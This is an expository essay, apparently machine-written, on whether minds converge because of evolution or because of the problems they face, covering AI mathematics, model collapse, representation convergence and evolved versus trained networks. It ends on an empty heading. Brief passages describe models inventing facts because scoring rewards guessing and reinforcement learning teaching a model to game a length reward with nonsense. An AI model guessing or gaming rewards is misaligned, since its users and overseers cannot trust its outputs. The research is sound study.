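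### Models as cultural technologies

Language models learn from a written record that people took thousands of years to build. Yiu, Kosoy and Gopnik (2023), in *Imitation versus Innovation*, argue that such a model should be thought of as a cultural technology that gives people access to what others know, like writing or a library, rather than as an individual agent. Cultural evolution needs imitation, which spreads existing knowledge, and innovation, which gets new knowledge from contact with the world. They argue that the models are very good at imitation but may need more than text and images to innovate.

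In one test, a person must hold a hot cup of coffee without a cardboard sleeve, and can use a coffee lid, a plant pot or a succulent. The lid has more to do with coffee, but the pot would protect the person's hand. Children aged three to seven chose the useful object in 85% of such problems, and adults in 96%. Language models of the time, such as GPT-3.5, were almost as good as people at saying which objects go together, but much worse at choosing the useful one, and in the coffee problem they tended to choose the lid.

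Those models are now very old, so their scores are mostly of historical interest. Farrell, Gopnik and colleagues (2025) make a more general argument in *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies*, comparing models to markets and bureaucracies, which also compress what many people know into something usable, such as a price. A model that reproduces the patterns in its data well on average should be most accurate in common situations and least accurate in entirely new ones. Farrell and Cosma Shalizi repeated this prediction in 2026, in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as social technology*. *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* (2026) argues the opposite, that generative AI has begun to act as an independent source of innovation.

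The argument from averages applies best to training on text, which rewards a model for matching what people wrote, whether or not it was true. It applies less well to training on checkable problems, where a wrong proof earns no reward even if many people would have written it. This training therefore favours something closer to what Yiu and colleagues call truth-seeking.

### New mathematics

Mathematics is a good test of the prediction because it is usually clear whether a result is new and correct. In 1946 Paul Erdős asked how many pairs among n points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. A 10-by-10 grid with unit spacing has 100 points and 180 such pairs. Erdős found grids that do better, but conjectured that no arrangement does much better. He thought that for any fixed δ > 0, the maximum number of pairs would be below n^(1+δ) once n is large enough.

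An unreleased OpenAI model disproved this in May 2026 by constructing arbitrarily large sets of n points with at least n^(1+δ) pairs at unit distance, for some fixed δ > 0. In *Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture* (Alon, Bloom and colleagues, 2026), nine mathematicians verify the argument and give a shorter version. They report that the model generated the mathematics in one attempt, and that people then worked with another AI system to improve the exposition.

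The construction treats each point as a complex number, so two points are one unit apart when their difference has absolute value 1. The proof uses algebraic number theory to find many such differences and builds the point sets from them. The tools already existed, but nobody had used them to get this result.

By July 2026 the AI model Fable had helped to find a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture. The conjecture was that a polynomial formula has a polynomial inverse, meaning another polynomial formula that undoes it, whenever it changes volumes by the same factor everywhere. For instance, the formula that turns (x, y) into (x + y², y) has an inverse that turns (x, y) into (x − y², y). The counterexample proves the conjecture false in three or more dimensions. Terence Tao, in "A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample", noted that the counterexample is extremely quick to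 verify and that a brute-force search would have been highly unlikely to find it.

Nobody had written down either result, so the models could not simply have passed them on. The prediction that language models do badly at anything novel is therefore too strong. They may still transmit more than they discover, but so do most people, including most mathematicians. The models inherited the conjectures, the number theory and the standards of proof from human culture, just as a human mathematician would have.

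A narrower version of the view is still defensible. Yiu and colleagues define innovation as extracting knowledge from the external world, whereas a mathematician can find and check a proof without observing anything. A discovery that depended on experiments a model had designed would test this version better than a proof would.

People quickly built on the unit-distance result, according to the dates in the sources that *Optimizing Explicit Unit-Distance Lower-Bound Certificates* (2026) draws on. OpenAI announced the disproof on 20 May. The next day someone asked on MathOverflow, a forum for research mathematicians, what the true exponent was, and an answer appeared two days later. An optimised certificate for an explicit bound followed on 6 June.

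AI systems have also built on each other's results. In September 2026 OpenAI released a proof that five colours are not enough to colour the plane if points one unit apart must differ in colour. Anthropic's model Claude noticed that part of the argument also applied to a single colour, and mathematicians used this to prove the new result in *Every n points in the plane contain (m1 + o(1)) n points with no unit distance* (2026), which followed in October. They produced the text and a computer-checkable proof with Claude, and had OpenAI's GPT audit the manuscript. This resembles how human researchers build on each other's work, though people were involved at every stage.

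### Accumulation among artificial agents

A system of many agents can do some of this by itself. *Stellar Colosseum* (2026) describes a system that worked on the unit-distance problem for 15 rounds, using Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro without internet access. After each round, it recorded partial results, objections and failed attempts, and used the record to choose what to try next. The system independently arrived at the central approach of OpenAI's proof and produced a 22-page draft. The developers already knew that the conjecture was false when they chose it, which is a considerable advantage over someone who has to guess.

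Agents that have never read human text provide a cleaner test of what accumulation requires. In 2024 Jonathan Cook and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train agents that could watch a member of the previous generation for part of the time and had to explore by themselves for the rest. Over several generations, these agents did better than agents that had the same total experience in a single lifetime. They did so only when the training balanced copying with independent exploration. The tasks were simple and fixed, so the experiment is evidence for accumulation but not for the open-endedness that Morgan and Feldman consider distinctively human.

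Passing text along a chain of language models is not enough to improve it. *Cultural evolution in populations of Large Language Models* (2024) describes simulations in which ten agents transformed each other's texts over ten generations. The agents' instructions and assigned personalities changed how the texts evolved, and the simulations reproduced several findings about human culture. But culture can change a great deal without improving, as fashion does.

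### Training on model output

Repeated copying can also destroy knowledge. In a 2024 study, Ilia Shumailov and colleagues trained a series of language models, each on text generated by the previous one. The later models got worse, and rare content tended to disappear first. Researchers call this model collapse.

If a technical term makes up one word in a thousand, and a model writes 1,000 words for its successor to learn from, the chance that the term never appears is 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 37%. A successor that has never seen the term is unlikely to use it. Henrich describes a similar danger in small societies, where a useful tool can disappear because few people happened to pass it on. People can sometimes reinvent a lost tool by working with the materials again, but a model that has only its predecessor's text has no comparable way to recover a lost term.

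Collapse is much less of a problem if the original text remains available. In 2024 Matthias Gerstgrasser and colleagues compared training each generation of models on only the newest data with training it on all the data so far. In a simple statistical model, the error after n generations is n times the first generation's if the data are replaced, but never more than about 1.64 times if they accumulate. Libraries help human culture in a similar way, since a reader can go back to Euclid's text instead of relying on 2,000 years of retelling.

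Yunzhen Feng and colleagues found that even an imperfect checker can prevent collapse by choosing which outputs the next model learns from. Henrich's formula gives a rough idea of why. Training on whatever a model writes is like having one learner, so ln N is zero. If the copying loss is 3 times the spread, quality then falls by about 2.4β each generation. If a checker keeps only the best of 100 attempts, ln N is 4.6, and quality rises by about 2.2β. This optimistically assumes that the checker can recognise the best attempt and that lucky improvements never run out.

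Mathematics and programming come closest to meeting the first of these assumptions, because a computer can check many proofs and run code. In most other fields, judging whether an idea is an improvement takes an experiment, a market or a long argument between people. *A social path to human-like artificial intelligence* (2024) attributes the continuing growth of human culture to population pressures, arms races and social relationships, which kept giving people new problems. A model trained on the resulting text inherits many of the solutions, but not automatically the pressures that produced them.

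## Universals derived from the problem, whatever solves it

Sharks and dolphins have similar bodies because both chase prey through water. *Lessons from Convergent Evolution for AI Alignment* (Kulveit and Hadshar, 2023) argues that some of the pressures behind such similarities may also act on AI systems. It adds that convergence always depends on certain conditions. Invertebrates in the same sea never evolved a dolphin's shape, so it matters whether AI systems meet the conditions that produced a given trait in animals.

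A rival explanation for cognitive universals is that minds may resemble each other because they face the same world with limited resources. Natural selection may be only one way of producing the features they share.

### Minsky's scarce resources and sparse ideas

Minsky (1985), in *Communication with Alien Intelligence*, expected that people could converse with cooperative aliens because both would think in similar ways. He gave two reasons but admitted that his arguments were very weak.

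Every problem-solver has limited time, space and materials, which is one reason to expect minds to represent the world as objects. A scene with 50 features has 2⁵⁰ possible subsets of features, about a quadrillion. A creature that treated each subset as a separate situation would never meet the same one twice, so it could not learn from experience. If the features belong to ten objects with five features each, each object has only 32 subsets, and the creature can apply all its mental machinery to one object at a time. Minsky thought aliens would need symbols for causes and goals as well as objects, because these help a mind work out which actions are worth taking.

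The other reason is that simple ideas are sparse, so a useful one often has no close alternative. His evidence was the Turing-machine experiment that Watumull and Chomsky later borrowed, which suggested that a search through simple processes finds ordinary arithmetic long before any rival. Arithmetic is also rigid. Someone who tries to leave out the number 4 has to say that 2 + 2 is something else, perhaps 5. Then 5 has to be even, and so do 7 and 9, and after enough of these changes the result differs from ordinary arithmetic only in the numbers' names.

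The argument is persuasive about which answers a mind will reach, but less so about how it will reach them. In 2025 Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic traced how the model Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. One internal pathway estimates the sum while another computes the last digit, 5. When the model was asked for its method, its explanation was the one taught in school, carrying the one. An alien could also get 95, but by a third method.

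The argument is weaker for objects, causes and goals, because Minsky worked it out only for arithmetic. He accepted that sparseness must fail at some point, since complicated things can have many variations. He also accepted that very advanced aliens might have concerns we could not understand. Although he wrote about evolving minds, his argument requires only scarce resources and a search that starts with simple ideas.

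### How far a lesson extends

A bird that gets sick from eating a butterfly has to decide whether to avoid a slightly paler one. In 1987 the psychologist Roger Shepard proposed a universal law for such cases: the tendency to treat two things alike falls exponentially with the psychological distance between them. Each extra unit of distance reduces that tendency by the same proportion.

Psychological distance can differ from physical distance. Violet and red are at opposite ends of the visible spectrum, but they look more alike than either looks like green. Shepard therefore used a method that places stimuli in a space with as few dimensions as possible, putting pairs closer together the more animals or people generalise between them. Hues form a circle in this space. The method assumes only that generalisation falls with distance, but in data from both pigeons and people it fell roughly exponentially.

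Shepard (1994), in *Perceptual-cognitive universals as reflections of the world*, derives the curve from uncertainty about how far a consequence extends. Suppose poisonous butterflies span a range of wing colours, and the bird knows only that the one it ate was in that range. If the range is 4 units wide and the eaten butterfly is equally likely to be anywhere in it, a butterfly d units away is poisonous with probability 1 − d/4, which falls in a straight line to zero at d = 4.

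But the bird doesn't know how wide the range is. If widths of 1, 2, 4 and 8 are equally likely, the average probability is 53% at a distance of 1, 31% at 2, 22% at 3 and 12.5% at 4. It falls steeply at first because the narrow ranges drop out first. Shepard found that almost any reasonable assumption about the widths gives an approximately exponential curve, and that the assumption which builds in the least information gives exactly

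g(d) = e^(−d/k)

Here g is the probability that the second object shares the consequence, and k depends only on the average size of the range.

Since chemical elements, compounds and species presumably form distinct kinds throughout the universe, Shepard suggested that the law "may have arisen wherever sufficiently advanced forms of life may have evolved". He thought natural selection would favour genes that build such facts into the mind over genes that leave each animal to learn them, because learning them can be fatal. But the derivation uses only kinds and uncertainty, so it should apply to any good learner.

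In *Connectionist Implementation of a Theory of Generalization*, Shepard and Kannappan reproduced the curve with a small neural network. This is weak evidence that training produces the curve, because they had already made the strengths of the network's connections fall off exponentially.

The evidence from living things is better. *Shepard's Universal Law Supported by Honeybees in Spatial Generalization* reports that bees follow the law for both the distance and the direction of a landmark, and *The Universal Law of Generalization Holds for Naturalistic Stimuli* (Marjieh, Jacoby and colleagues, 2023) extended the human evidence to more natural stimuli. However, *On the Dynamics of Generalization* (Staddon and Reid, 1990) pointed out that experimental data often follow a bell curve, in which small differences from the original stimulus hardly affect the response. Imprecise perception could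 give an exponential curve this rounded top, but the curve's exact shape is less certain than the name "universal law" implies.

Shepard's account of colour vision depends more on local conditions. Natural surfaces reflect light in ways that take five to eight dimensions to describe, but most people see colour in only three. He noticed that daylight varies in about three ways: its overall brightness, the amount of light at the red end, and the amount at the blue end. Three dimensions are enough to correct for these changes, so that a leaf looks equally green at noon and at sunset. He thought the same might hold on other planets with a star and an atmosphere. But most mammals have two kinds of colour receptor and many birds have four, so the pressure towards exactly three can't be very strong.

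### The same law from a limited channel

In 2018 Sims, in *Efficient coding explains the universal law of generalization in human perception*, derived the exponential curve without assuming that the world contains natural kinds. He treated perception as a channel that can carry only a limited amount of information, so some mistakes are unavoidable. The best such channel makes costly mistakes rarely and cheap ones more often. Information theory gives the probability that it reports y when the stimulus is x:

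p(y | x) ∝ q(y) × e^(−bL(x, y))

L is the penalty for mistaking x for y, q(y) is how often the channel reports y overall, and b increases with the channel's capacity. Shepard's measure of generalisation compares confusions between two stimuli with correct reports of each, so q cancels out. If the penalty is the same in both directions and correct reports have no penalty, the measure is e^(−bL). If the measure is 0.5 for a penalty of 1, it is 0.25 for a penalty of 2.

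The exponential curve fitted experiments on sight, hearing, touch and taste, but this evidence is weakened because Sims had to infer how serious each error was from the same confusions he was explaining. A better test used JPEG, the common format for compressing photographs, because its algorithm shows which errors it treats as serious. JPEG's confusions between pixel values also followed an exponential curve. JPEG did not evolve and does not learn, so this regularity can arise without evolution or a mind.

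Systems that follow the same law can still differ greatly. *Same Compression Principle, Different Geometry* (Caglar, Mediano and Lin, 2026) compared people with 18 artificial vision networks on blurred, faded or otherwise distorted pictures. Sims's framework described the errors of both fairly well. But people lost accuracy gradually as the pictures got worse, while most of the networks performed well up to a point and then failed abruptly. CLIP, a network trained on pictures with captions, was about as accurate as people, but its accuracy fell more abruptly. Training on distorted pictures brought one group of networks closer to the human pattern, but they lost some accuracy.

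### Do networks come to represent the same world?

*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) claims more broadly that neural networks with different designs, data and goals are converging on one statistical model of reality. The name refers to Plato's cave, where prisoners see only the shadows of real things. In this analogy, the shadows are the pictures and sentences used to train the networks.

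A network represents each input as a long list of numbers, so researchers can measure which inputs it represents as similar. Huh and colleagues took about 1,000 captioned pictures and found the ten pictures nearest to each one in a vision network. They then found the ten captions nearest to that picture's caption in a language model trained only on text, and counted how many of the ten matched. The overlap with vision networks was greater for better language models. Among 78 vision networks, the more capable ones also had more similar representations.

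Huh and colleagues suggest that fewer representations work for many tasks than for a few, that larger networks are more likely to find the best representation, and that training favours simple solutions. They also show mathematically how pictures and text could lead to the same representation. Some networks learn to represent two things as similar if they occur together more often than by chance. If two colours each appear in 10% of scenes and together in 4%, they occur together four times as often as chance predicts. If text records the same events as pictures, this ratio is the same in both. They recovered roughly the human arrangement of colours from pictures alone and from text alone.

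The agreement was far from complete. The highest score between language and vision was 0.16, or between one and two shared neighbours out of ten, though chance would give only about 0.01. Huh and colleagues also point out that no picture conveys "I believe in the freedom of speech", and that systems built for a single narrow purpose might not converge.

In *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) found that some measures of similarity between networks rise with network size even when there is no real similarity. Larger networks represent inputs with longer lists of numbers, which match better by chance, and deeper networks have more layers in which to look for a match. To correct for this, they shuffled the captions among the pictures and measured how much similarity remained. After the correction, the correlation between a language model's ability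 and its overall similarity to vision networks fell from 0.86 to 0.45 on one common measure but stayed near 0.85 on the nearest-neighbour measure. Networks therefore seem to converge on which things are close to each other, but not on how far apart things are.

*Back into Plato's Cave* (2026) found that even this agreement is coarse. Language and vision networks agree on broad categories almost as well as two networks of the same kind, but agree less about the order within a category. Both might group dogs together, for example, but differ on which dogs are most alike. The paper also found that alignment levels off among recent language models. *Where Does Alignment Emerge and What Does It Mean* (Herbst, Roschmann and colleagues, 2026) found that the upward trend continues in newer models if the captions are clean and informative, though agreement between language and vision is still well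 below agreement between networks of the same kind.

Researchers also disagree about what the similarity between networks means. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) calls the evidence for convergence overwhelming but finds no consensus on what the networks are converging to. *From Plato to Aristotle* (2026) argues that what two networks share depends on the criterion used to compare them. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) suggests that some of the alignment may be spurious correlation rather than a shared grasp of reality. The shuffling test makes chance an unlikely explanation for the shared neighbours, but they could come from the people who took the photographs and wrote the text. A language model's colour circle, for example, may reflect human eyesight. A cleaner test would use recordings that no person had chosen or described.

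### Why a compact description might favour the same features

Artificial networks trained to recognise objects also predict activity in the visual cortex of monkeys fairly well. Dittrich and Kinne (2025), in *The Information-Theoretic Imperative and Compression Efficiency*, argue that brains and networks converge because both have to predict a changing world with limited resources. A representation that relies on unstable clues incurs a penalty whenever those clues fail, which they call an "exception tax".

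Suppose a network recognises cows partly by the grass around them. It gives the right answer a probability of 0.95 when a cow stands on grass and 0.05 when it stands on sand. The loss in bits is −log₂ of that probability, so it is 0.07 for a cow on grass and 4.3 for a cow on sand. A second network uses only the cow's shape and gives the right answer a probability of 0.8 everywhere, so its loss is always 0.32 bits. Counting only pictures of cows, the second network has the lower average loss once more than about 6% of the cows are on sand. In a varied enough world, evolution and gradient descent should therefore both favour shape.

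Dittrich and Kinne use the same reasoning to predict differences. Brains have little energy to spare, so they should signal sparsely, while artificial networks with plenty of computing power can sustain dense activity. The reasoning is weak because it can fit both similarities and differences. But they do propose a test: keep the data and network design the same, and vary only the range of changes the network encounters in training. If they are right, networks trained on the changes an animal encounters should become more brain-like, and their accuracy on familiar pictures should not fully explain the increase.

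### A different task, different errors

Language models share much of our world but learn a task that no animal faces, predicting the next word in text from the internet. *Embers of Autoregression* (2023), by Thomas McCoy and colleagues, argues that this task explains many of the models' odd errors. McCoy's team asked GPT-4 to decode sentences written in a cipher that shifts every letter by a fixed number of places. GPT-4 succeeded 51% of the time when the answer was a likely sentence and 13% when it was an unlikely one, although following the rule is equally easy in both cases.

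The error makes sense for a system that learned to predict text. Suppose the letters support the correct but odd reading ten times as strongly as an ordinary one, but the ordinary reading is 100 times as common in text. The ordinary reading is then ten times as probable overall. Weighing evidence this way helps with smudged handwriting but can give the wrong answer when the task is to apply an exact rule. GPT-4 was also better at multiplying by 9/5 and adding 32, which converts Celsius to Fahrenheit, than at a similar calculation with no common use.

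Training models to reason reduced these errors without removing them. McCoy and colleagues tested OpenAI's o1 in 2024, and its accuracy on the cipher ranged from 47% for the least likely sentences to 92% for the most likely. In 2025 An Vo and colleagues showed newer models, including OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, pictures of familiar things with a detail changed, such as an animal with an extra leg or an Adidas logo with a fourth stripe. The models counted correctly only about 17% of the time, and most of their wrong answers were the usual number. They recognised the animal, as a person would, but often answered from expectation rather than from the picture. A model can avoid the problem with ciphers by writing and running a program to decode them, since the program's output doesn't depend on how common the sentence is.

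The task can also explain the habit of guessing. Adam Kalai and colleagues argued in 2025 that language models make up facts partly because most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess with a 10% chance of being right earns 0.1 points on average, so guessing is always worthwhile. If a wrong answer lost a point, the same guess would earn −0.8 on average, and training on that score would favour admitting ignorance. Animals are often penalised for wrong guesses too, since eating the wrong mushroom can kill them.

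## Experiments that change the optimiser or the training choices

The cleanest way to test whether a trait depends on natural selection is to train the same network twice, once with gradient descent and once with mutation and selection. Both runs would use the same task, data, score and architecture (the layout of the network's neurons and connections). Researchers would then compare how the two networks behave and work inside. They would need several runs of each kind, because even two networks trained by gradient descent differ if they start from different random weights.

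A crow and a language model differ in too many ways for a comparison between them to isolate the effect of the optimiser or the training choices. The crow has a body, can starve, lives among animals that steal food and grew its brain from a small genome, while the model learned from human text. If crows turned out to be more curious than language models, any of these differences could be the reason.

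Even in a laboratory, it isn't obvious how to compare selection and gradient descent fairly. Selection tests many networks in each generation and gradient descent improves just one, so researchers have to decide whether to match the runs by experience, computing time or final score. Whitelam and colleagues' proof implies that the two methods would give much the same result if mutations were tiny and the loss stayed fixed. Real experiments use larger mutations, and nobody has yet run one that meets every condition.

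### Two networks that draw the same skull

Kumar, Clune and colleagues (2025), in *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning*, examined networks from Picbreeder, a website where people bred pictures. Each picture came from its own network, which computed the colour of each pixel from its position. A visitor saw 15 pictures and chose one or more as parents, and a program mutated their networks to make the next 15. The networks started small and occasionally gained neurons and connections. One lineage eventually produced a picture of a skull.

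The researchers rewrote the skull network in standard layers without changing what it computed. They then took a second network with the same layers and random weights and trained it to copy the skull image, using 100,000 steps of gradient descent, until the two pictures looked identical.

The two networks are organised very differently inside. Plotting a neuron's response at every pixel produces a picture, so the researchers could see what each neuron contributed. In the evolved network, left-right symmetry appears early and later layers build on it, with different neurons for features such as the eyes and mouth. In the trained network, nothing is symmetric until the final layer. Changing one weight in the evolved network could open the skull's mouth or make it wink, while changing one in the trained network only distorted the picture. Kumar and colleagues call the trained network's organisation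 a fractured entangled representation, fractured because separate mechanisms handle what should be one regularity, and entangled because unrelated features interfere with each other. They found the same contrast in networks that draw a butterfly and an apple.

Huh and colleagues' evidence that capable networks come to represent the same things as similar doesn't rule this out, because two networks could do that and still be organised very differently.

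The evolved network and the one trained by gradient descent differed in more than the optimiser, so the comparison doesn't establish that evolution itself produces tidier minds. People chose the parents of the evolved network, and people like symmetry. They were often not trying to make a skull, whereas gradient descent had the finished skull as its target from the first step. The evolved network also grew gradually.

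Woolley and Stanley (2011), in *On The Deleterious Effects Of A Priori Objectives On Evolution And Representation*, kept evolution but made existing Picbreeder images its targets. The evolutionary runs failed to reproduce the original results, and Woolley and Stanley argued that the algorithm was not to blame. According to Kumar and colleagues, the resulting networks had more neurons and connections than the originals, which suggests the same kind of disorder. They therefore allow that searching without a fixed target may matter more than the choice of optimiser.

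That would still be relevant to evolved minds, because natural selection has no finished animal to copy either. But people chose the parents in Picbreeder by taste, which is very different from selection by survival. *In Search of the Ingredients of Open-Endedness* (Earle, Arulkumaran and Risi, 2026) describes a rerun of the website in which AI models chose the pictures. Comparing the insides of the networks that produced those pictures with the insides of the original networks would help show how much of the tidiness came from people.

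### Can gradient descent be tidy too?

Two groups have since trained more orderly networks with gradient descent. In *Are UFOs Real?*, Sheppard, Albalak and colleagues (2026) added a second network that tries to compress the first one's internal activity, and penalised the first for activity that the second couldn't compress. Irregular patterns are hard to compress, so training now favoured regular ones. The resulting butterfly networks were more symmetric internally, though not from every random start, and they drew the butterfly's body slightly less accurately. On a separate task, division in arithmetic that wraps around at 97, the most effective version of the penalty cut the training typically needed to solve unseen problems from 98,000 steps to 8,000.

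In *Compositionality Emerges in a Narrow Depth-Connectivity Regime*, Do, Shah and colleagues (2026) repeatedly removed neurons that duplicated others and retrained what was left, which reduced one network from 5,477 connections to 343. They then changed each remaining weight slightly and asked an AI model whether the network's picture still showed the same object. Some of the changes now left the object recognisable. Networks pruned to the same size by three standard methods scored zero on this test. The number of layers also mattered, and the best number differed from picture to picture.

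Both results count against the idea that only evolution can produce this organisation. They don't show that ordinary gradient descent tends towards it, since people who had seen the evolved networks had to intervene to get each result.

The difference in organisation can affect how much a network forgets when it is retrained. In *Unified Factored Representations Resist Catastrophic Forgetting*, Lehman and Stanley (2026) retrained skull networks on only part of the picture, to open and then close the mouth, for 30 cycles. The evolved network kept the rest of the face intact, while the face drawn by the gradient-trained network gradually deteriorated. The test somewhat favoured the evolved network, because the open-mouth target was made by changing one of that network's own weights. The evolved network also did better on two targets made by an image-editing model, though some other targets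 of this kind worked less well. When the new target was an arbitrary X painted on one side of the skull, both kinds of network forgot badly.

Lehman and Stanley also built a network by hand that used one mechanism to compute both sides of the V-shaped function |x|. It too resisted forgetting, provided the changes were small and symmetric. Since this network had not evolved, the protection seems to come from how a network is organised, however that organisation arose.

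### Evolution between lives, learning within them

Animals inherit a brain that selection has shaped, and they then learn during their lives. Midler and Pan Vazquez (2025), in *Evolution imposes an inductive bias that alters and accelerates learning dynamics*, imitated this with small networks on two tasks: balancing a pole on a moving cart, and learning the attributes of things, such as canaries, that belong to nested categories.

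One study trained the same network by gradient descent alone and by selection alone on each of two tasks, which is close to the ideal test. On the first task, both networks balanced a pole on a cart for the full 1,000 time steps, though they pushed the cart somewhat differently. On the second, both learned to tell plants from animals before finer distinctions such as birds from fish. Changing the optimiser didn't change the order of learning, so that order seems to come from the structure of the data.

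The next experiment combined evolution with gradient descent. In each generation, gradient descent trained every network briefly, and those that then performed best became parents. Their offspring inherited the parents' weights from before this training, with small random changes, so nothing a parent learned passed directly to its offspring. Selection favoured networks that learned well over networks that already performed well before training.

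After 2,000 generations, the newborn networks kept the pole up for about 5 time steps, no better than untrained networks. On the category task, however, they learned much faster. A network with random weights needed 1,597 passes through the data to reach the required accuracy, while one with 4,000 generations of ancestors needed 148. The evolved network also no longer learned the broad categories first. The faster learning supports the Baldwin effect, in which selection for learning ability speeds up learning even though learned knowledge isn't inherited.

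The saving looks less impressive if we count the ancestors' training too. If the population stayed at 100 networks, each trained for 100 passes, 4,000 generations add up to 40 million passes. Every generation also faced the same task, so the evolved network may have been good at learning only that task. Gradient descent can also prepare a network to learn quickly, as it does in MAML++. The important factor seems to be a slow process that sets up a fast one, and the slow process need not be selection.

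### Tuning language models by mutation

Evolution strategies are a family of methods that improve a system by trying out random changes. Qiu, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution Strategies at Scale*, applied one to whole language models with billions of weights. In each round they made 30 copies of the model, added random noise to every weight in each copy and scored the copies on a task. The update was

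s → s + α × (average of Zε)

where s stands for all the weights, ε is a copy's noise, Z is how far its score was above or below average, and α sets the size of the step. Suppose there are just two copies, and the noise on one weight is +1 in the copy with Z = 1 and −1 in the copy with Z = −1. The average is 1, so the weight rises by α. This is a loose imitation of natural selection, because every copy contributes to a single new model and none founds a lineage of its own.

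The researchers compared the evolution strategy with reinforcement learning on Countdown, a puzzle in which the model must combine given numbers to reach a target. One Qwen model with 3 billion weights solved 10% of the puzzles before tuning, 32.5% after the best reinforcement learning and 60.5% after the evolution strategy. Both methods used the same number of practice puzzles.

When Qiu and colleagues rewarded a model only for short answers, reinforcement learning sometimes taught it to write short strings of nonsense, unless a strong enough penalty kept it close to the original model. The evolution strategy never did this, even without a penalty. They explain that the evolution strategy favours weights that still score well after random changes, and that narrow tricks rarely keep working after such changes. Biologists expect something similar in organisms with high mutation rates, where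 a robust type can outcompete a fitter but more fragile one. If the explanation is right, the difference is an effect of working by mutation, though the evidence comes from one model and one simple reward.

Later comparisons show a smaller advantage for the evolution strategy. *Matching Accuracy, Different Geometry* (Hoy, Wang and Pan, 2026) used a newer Qwen model and four tasks. After 100 rounds, the evolution strategy was slightly ahead of reinforcement learning on three tasks and behind on chemistry. On Countdown it scored 75.1%, compared with 74.5% for reinforcement learning, so the large gap that Qiu and colleagues found probably depends on the model and the settings.

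However, the evolution strategy had changed the weights about 90 times as much. After the model had learned all four tasks in turn, its score on a general knowledge test had fallen from 77.5% to 73.8% with the evolution strategy and risen to 78.3% with reinforcement learning. The evolution strategy scored higher on a test of following instructions. Abdi and colleagues (2026), in *Evolutionary Strategies lead to Catastrophic Forgetting in LLMs*, also found that an evolution strategy made models forget earlier skills, though they tracked only one such skill.

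Hoy and colleagues explain the extra movement as a random walk. Most weights hardly affect the task, so with only 30 copies their noise doesn't average out, and they wander. If there are d such weights and N copies, the expected distance after T rounds is

α√(dT/N)

With their settings (α = 0.00075, d ≈ 4 billion, N = 30 and T = 100), the formula gives 87, and they measured 87.3. After 400 rounds it gives 173, and they measured 173.0. Almost all of the movement was therefore random, much like genetic drift in a small population. Models partway between the two solutions worked about as well as the solutions themselves, which also suggests that the two methods had found much the same skill.

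These experiments provide little evidence about where a mind comes from, because gradient descent had already trained the models on human text. But they show that two optimisers can reach similar scores with different side effects, which comparing scores alone would miss.

### A warning from grid cells

Rats and other mammals have neurons called grid cells, which help the brain keep track of position. Each one becomes active at many places, which form a triangular lattice across the floor. Cueva and Wei (2018) used gradient descent to train networks to work out their location from their own movements. Their paper, *Emergence of grid-like representations by training recurrent neural networks*, reported that some artificial neurons developed grid-like patterns. A DeepMind team reported a similar result the same year. Navigation seemed to require grid cells, whatever the optimiser.

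Rylan Schaeffer, Mikail Khona and Ila Fiete challenged this in *No Free Lunch from Deep Learning in Neuroscience* (2022). They trained many networks with different settings. Most learned to track their position, but few developed grid cells. Much depended on what the networks were trained to output. One influential model was trained to reproduce the activity of simulated place cells, neurons that are each active around one spot, rather than to output its coordinates. Lattices appeared when each place cell's activity formed a peak surrounded by a dip and this pattern had a suitable width. Networks trained to output plain coordinates could navigate without lattices.

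In *When and why grid cells appear or not in trained path integrators*, Ben Sorscher, Surya Ganguli and colleagues, who had developed that model, argued in reply that their theory had already predicted which settings would work, and that grid cells appear reliably in those settings. According to the theory, the dip makes patterns with one particular spacing the most useful. If neurons also can't have negative activity, the best pattern is a triangular lattice, formed by adding three sets of waves at 60 degrees to each other.

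The reply is a good answer to the objection that the result was a fluke. But it doesn't support the stronger claim that any good navigator needs grid cells, because the prediction depends on place cells of the right shape as well as on the task. In 2023 Schaeffer, Fiete and colleagues obtained grid cells without simulated place cells, using a training objective they designed from ideas about what makes a good code for position.

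The same problem could affect any cognitive universal found in a trained network. If a trait appears in only 5% of possible designs, someone who tries 50 designs at random has a 92% chance of seeing it at least once. Reporting only the successes would make the trait look like a consequence of the task. Researchers therefore need to report how often a trait appears across many reasonable designs.

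### A test for curiosity

The comparisons of optimisers above cover balancing, learning categories, drawing and solving problems, but not sociality, communication, curiosity or theory of mind. Experiments on those traits have mostly kept gradient descent and changed the task.

Communication is the trait that has come closest to being tested with both optimisers. In 2007 Dario Floreano and colleagues used artificial selection on robots that could flash lights while looking for food. Useful signals evolved readily in groups of close relatives and when whole groups competed, but unrelated robots selected as individuals evolved deceptive signals. Cao and colleagues trained negotiating networks by gradient descent, and these used their symbols well only when they shared a reward. The two results suggest that shared interests matter more than the optimiser, although the tasks and networks were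 too different for a controlled comparison. Such a comparison would be especially useful for the social traits, which Grimmer's equivalence proof doesn't cover.

Curiosity would be easier to test, since the test needs only one agent at a time. Suppose a small network forages at patches like the starlings', with a 1-second trip, a 10-second wait and food half the time. On arrival, the network can give up a tenth of a meal to see a light that shows whether food is coming. The light is useless if the network has to wait regardless, but if it can leave early, the light cuts the average visit from 11 seconds to 6 and is worth up to about 0.23 of a meal.

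Researchers could train four groups of these networks, one for each combination of optimiser and world. All would start from the same sets of random weights and be scored on food in the same way. The researchers would then move every network to unfamiliar feeding places where leaving is impossible and using the light still takes away a tenth of a meal. If selection itself produces a preference for information, the evolved networks should use the light more often than the gradient-trained networks from the same world. If the training problem produces it, both groups trained where leaving was possible should keep using the light, and the other two should not.

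Some of these purchases might be just habit, so the researchers should also offer the networks a kind of useless information to buy that they had never seen. To avoid the grid-cell problem, the researchers would repeat everything with different network sizes, learning rates and mutation rates. This is quite feasible, since Midler and Pan Vazquez ran all their simulations on a laptop.

A more ambitious version would let each network learn during its life from an inner reward that either selection or gradient descent had set beforehand. Animals seem to work more like this. A lasting taste for information is also most likely to appear in this version, because an animal that learns the light is useless may still enjoy seeing it.

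## What happens when AI models are themselves copied and selected

Language models in commercial use can go through both kinds of optimisation. Gradient descent shapes each model, and then companies and users decide which models to keep, copy and build on. A population of models could come under natural selection even though no single model evolved. As with organisms, selection would require variation, heredity and differential success.

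### Checking the conditions

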